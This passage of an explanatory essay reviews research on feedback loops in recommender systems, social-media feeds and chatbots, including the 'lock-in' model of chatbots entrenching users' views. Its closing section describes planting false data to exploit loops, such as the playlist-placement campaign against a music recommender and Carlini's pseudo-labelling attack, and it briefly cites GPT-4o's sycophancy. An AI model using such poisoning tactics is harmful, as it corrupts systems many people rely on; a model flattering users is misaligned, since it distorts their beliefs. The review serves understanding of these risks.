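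### Recommendations and clicks

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because people can't click on items the system never shows them. If a person starts clicking on a narrower range of items, the model's estimate of that person or the person's own tastes may have changed. Simulations can separate these explanations by holding either the estimate or the tastes fixed.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender based on each user's true tastes. When they trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. When they retrained the recommenders on new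 clicks in every round, choices kept becoming more alike, with no matching gain in how much users valued them. In a preliminary test, reweighting the clicks made choices more varied and more valuable to users.

The result depends partly on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender currently rated as most similar, then measured how many choices the two had in common. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and paired users by their true tastes instead. With this one-line change to the code, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did. Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random, which doesn't depend on the recommender's ratings of similarity, and still found that all four common recommenders made choices more alike.

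*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose tastes change. A user's interest in an item determines the chance of a click. For items that people can grow to like, interest rises by a fixed step after a click and falls by the same step when the user ignores the item. With a step of 0.01 and a 73% chance of a click, interest rises by about 0.005 on average each time the item appears. As interest grows, clicks become more likely and the average rise gets larger.

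This runaway growth depends on clicks and non-clicks having effects of equal size. Otherwise the steps could cancel out on average, as they do when a network trains on labels drawn from its own probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad conditions, a user's interest in an item becomes extreme if the system keeps showing it. The recommender affects only how quickly this happens. Of the five methods they compared, random recommendation made interests extreme most slowly, and methods with perfect information about the user did so faster than those that had to learn from clicks. Continually adding new items and limiting how often the system shows each one can prevent interests from becoming extreme. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent, whereas many recommenders use one person's clicks to decide what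 to show others.

Few researchers have tested remedies with the feedback loop running. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining or on live users. They also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first later failed.

### Experiments with real users

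Experiments on people give less support to the idea that recommendations quickly change tastes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four, depending on the participant, took the same side as the video they had just watched.

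The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives watched by 12 points. Choosing at random from the same lists would have changed the share by about 12 points, so the difference in the videos offered could account for these shifts.

Opinions hardly changed. The exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates on a scale from 0 to 1. A fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos, found no substantial effect either. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, so months of viewing might still have an effect.

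Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which automated accounts first copied real users' viewing histories and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history. This suggests the recommender's estimate of a user was easy to change.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found larger effects over a longer period. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a final survey. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. The share following conservative accounts rose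 from 8.0% to 11.7%.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm, so posts from those accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds. But people who had opted out of the default algorithmic feed before the experiment may also have differed from those who had kept it.

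Neither switch had a significant effect on people's party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. The algorithm promoted conservative posts in general, so the experiment shows that a feed can shift some opinions in one direction. It is weaker evidence that a feed strengthens whatever each user already believes. The researchers didn't measure whether the users' new behaviour changed the algorithm when X retrained it.

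### Chatbots and their users

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots and their users can form a similar loop. Users absorb views from a chatbot, and developers then train new versions on data from those users. Repetition of the users' earlier opinions can then look like independent support for those opinions. User ratings, like those that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, are one way for users' opinions to get back into training.

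In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one chatbot and many users all estimate the same unknown number. The users keep taking noisy measurements and combine them with the chatbot's estimate, which is itself a combination of the users' estimates. More confident estimates get more weight, but the chatbot scales down each user's confidence by a trust factor λ₁, and each user scales down the chatbot's confidence by a trust factor λ₂. With n users, the total weight of a piece of evidence is multiplied by nλ₁λ₂ each time it passes from the users to the chatbot and back.

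If that product is 0.9, a measurement and all its echoes add up to ten times its proper weight (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). The users become overconfident, but new measurements can still correct them. If the product is 1.1, the fiftieth echo alone has about 117 times the original weight. Early measurements then overwhelm later ones, and the belief becomes entrenched because new evidence can no longer correct it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates in this case almost never settle on the true value. With 100 users, entrenchment happens whenever both trust factors are above 0.1.

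The final estimate may still be close to the truth because it is a weighted average of early measurements. If 100 users make independent errors, it will usually miss by about a tenth of one user's typical error or less. A large mistake would require many users to start with similar errors. In the model, nobody corrects for the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

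They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as users and the same model as the chatbot. The chatbot summarised the users' opinions on a contested topic, and the users read the summary and revised their views. On all four topics, opinion converged near one end of the scale.

The weights stayed fixed throughout. The model's own leanings could have produced this convergence, as a shared prior can in a chain of learners. An experimenter could check by starting some groups with a majority on one side and others with a majority on the other. If all the groups ended on the same side, the model's leanings would be the more likely cause.

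Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should decline over time, and the decline should speed up when OpenAI releases a version trained on newer human data.

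By their main measure, variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards at all three version changes they could examine. They then tracked each of the most active 1% of users on six measures of variety. All six pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed around the same dates. A new version might also change what people ask because it answers differently. People can also write about fewer ideas without changing their beliefs. The data don't show that users' changed views affected the training of later versions, so a chatbot may influence its users without forming a loop with them. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

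### Exploiting a loop on purpose

The policing urn shows how a feedback loop could help someone who plants false data. Suppose North and South have equal crime rates and five true records each, and someone adds five false records for North. North then has 10 of the 15 records, and its expected share of patrols stays at 67% indefinitely. If the officer divided patrols evenly instead, 1,000 more discoveries would leave North with about 510 of 1,015 records, or 50.2%.

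The false data are the same in both cases, so the loop accounts for the difference. The loop preserves the false lead but doesn't enlarge it on average. Timing also matters. Five false records added after 1,000 true ones would change North's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The down-weighting correction would gradually remove the effect in either case.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested a coordinated campaign on a music recommender from the streaming service Deezer. They trained it on a public collection of Spotify playlists, after simulated fans had each added the same new song to one playlist. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow others, so the song's position matters. One strategy puts it right after the rarest song in the playlist, because few other songs follow that one in the data. Another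 puts it just before a popular song, so that many fans place it in similar positions.

With as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01% of the training data, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times the fans' share of playlists. Putting the song in the same position in every playlist achieved little, so the fans' success came mainly from careful placement rather than a large volume of data. The experiment didn't include a feedback loop.

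On a live service, listeners who discovered the song might promote it further by adding it to their own playlists. Measuring the effect of this loop would require retraining the recommender with and without those additions. The song was also new, so the fans created a new preference in the recommender. The recommender already favors established artists, with 10% of artists receiving 80% of its recommendations.

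More conventional attacks on recommenders add false data directly, through fake profiles and ratings. Carlini's attack on pseudo-labelling relied much more on a feedback loop, because the wrong labels came from the network's own predictions.
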